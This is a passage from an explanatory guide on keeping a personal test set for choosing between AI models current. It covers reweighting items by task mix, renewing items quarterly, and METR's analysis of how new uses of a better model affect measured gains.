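Halving the weights makes the total error slightly larger here. It helps only when A's score moves by more than about 0.64 points a month, or nearly 8 points a year, which would be an unusually large change. If the example user gradually replaced all her code changes with lookups over a year, A's score would rise by only 3.9 points. With so few items, chance error matters more than the items' age, so she shouldn't be too quick to discard old ones.

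She can correct for a change in her mix of tasks without discarding any items or drawing new ones. Her log contains up-to-date counts of each type, and an old code change can still represent recent ones. Suppose that in the last 90 days she asked for 300 lookups, 300 pieces of writing, 350 code changes and 50 decisions. Weighting each type's results by these counts gives frequency scores of 83.3% for A and 85.2% for B, so B now leads.

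The correction fails if the tasks within a type have changed too. Some developers in METR's trial said they attempted different types of task once they had AI agents, to take advantage of AI's strengths. If the example user used to ask for single functions and now asks for whole programs, her old code changes are a poor guide to the new ones, however she weights them. Age weights are worth considering in that case.

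Age weights favor recent tasks, as a list made from memory does, but the user chooses the weights, knows their values, and can remove them to see whether they changed the ranking.

### Renewing the test set

A simple way to keep a set of 60 up to date is to retire the 15 oldest items each quarter and replace them with 15 drawn at random from the quarter that has just ended. Each item then stays for a year.

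The 45 items that remain let her compare results across quarters. Suppose model B scored 88% last quarter and a new model scores 84% on the renewed set. The new model may be worse, or the new items may be harder. She can compare the two models on the 45 items both have attempted, then run B on the other 15 to compare them on the full set. She should save the old answers as well as the grades, in case the provider withdraws B or her standards rise.

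Running the same model on the 15 retired items and the 15 new ones is a rough test of whether her tasks have become harder. With so few items, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of nearly 12 points, so the test will detect only a very large change.

She should retire items by age. Retiring the ones that every model now passes would again select on outcome. ezyang suggests making a test harder once models can pass it, for example by removing source code from the prompt. The harder test separates strong models better, but it no longer matches what the user asked.

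The number of tasks an item represents can differ between quarters. If she submitted 1,000 tasks in one quarter and 1,500 in another, an item from the first represents 67 tasks and one from the second represents 100. Her weights need to reflect this difference, or the busy quarter will count for too little.

### New uses for a better model

A better model can change what people ask for. Making and analysing images and other media grew from 2% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues found a large spike in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities, and use stayed above its old level after the spike faded. Someone who had built a test set that March might have included no image tasks, and so couldn't have used it to measure the main thing the update offered. OpenAI links a more recent rise, to 7.8%, with the release of ChatGPT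 Images 2.0 in April 2026, but this is weaker evidence because 7.8% is barely above the mid-2025 level.

In a note on how people reallocate their time when AI speeds up some tasks, METR (2026) explains what a sample of old tasks leaves out. Its example is an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half making code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a code change takes but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still divides the day equally, they finish four documents and eight code changes.

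With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 50%. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures. For example, if the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to 5.7, or by 41%.

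The gain measured on old tasks is a lower limit on the real gain, because the engineer can always keep the old mix and will change it only for something better. The gain measured on new tasks is an upper limit, because they include work that nobody would have done if it took as long as it does without AI. The more AI changes how long tasks take relative to each other, the further apart the limits are. In METR's second example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The gain is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones, while value rises by 124%, so the old tasks show only about half of the real gain.

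The same reasoning applies to the example user's test set. Her old items understate what a new model is worth if it can do valuable tasks that her present model can't and she is free to take them up. They don't understate it if an employer decides what she works on, or if the new model is better by the same proportion at everything, since she then has no reason to change her mix of tasks. METR's argument also assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task. If she trusts a new model too much, she may start giving it work that it does badly and end up worse off than if she had kept to her old tasks, in which case the old items overstate the gain.

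New uses can also be worth very little. METR uses the name "Cadillac Task" for something a person does only because AI has made it easy. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected a gap like this because people take up easy, less important tasks, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. The figures are doubtful because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and an earlier METR study found that developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points.

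The time a new use saves can therefore overstate its stakes. Suppose model C does exactly as well as A on all the user's old types of task, but can also turn her spoken notes into a formatted report, which neither A nor B can do. She would use this 60 times in 90 days, C would succeed 90% of the time, and a failure would do no harm. Making each report by hand would take 40 minutes, which equals about 13 lookups. But she never made them by hand, and she would have spent at most 15 minutes to get one, so each is worth 5 lookups.

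C ties with A on her old tasks, and the reports add $60 \times 0.9 \times 5 = 270$ to C's value. B leads A by 552 on the old tasks, so B is still the best choice. If she had counted the full 40 minutes, the reports, which she had never thought worth doing, would have added 720 and put C first.

To discover uses like this, she has to try the new model and log her requests. The first week or two will probably include a lot of experimenting, as the spike in image messages suggests, so the following month is a better period to sample. She should run every candidate on the tasks from the trial as well as on the old items. If she tries only C, she will collect the new uses that suit C and none that suit B, so B needs a trial of the same length.
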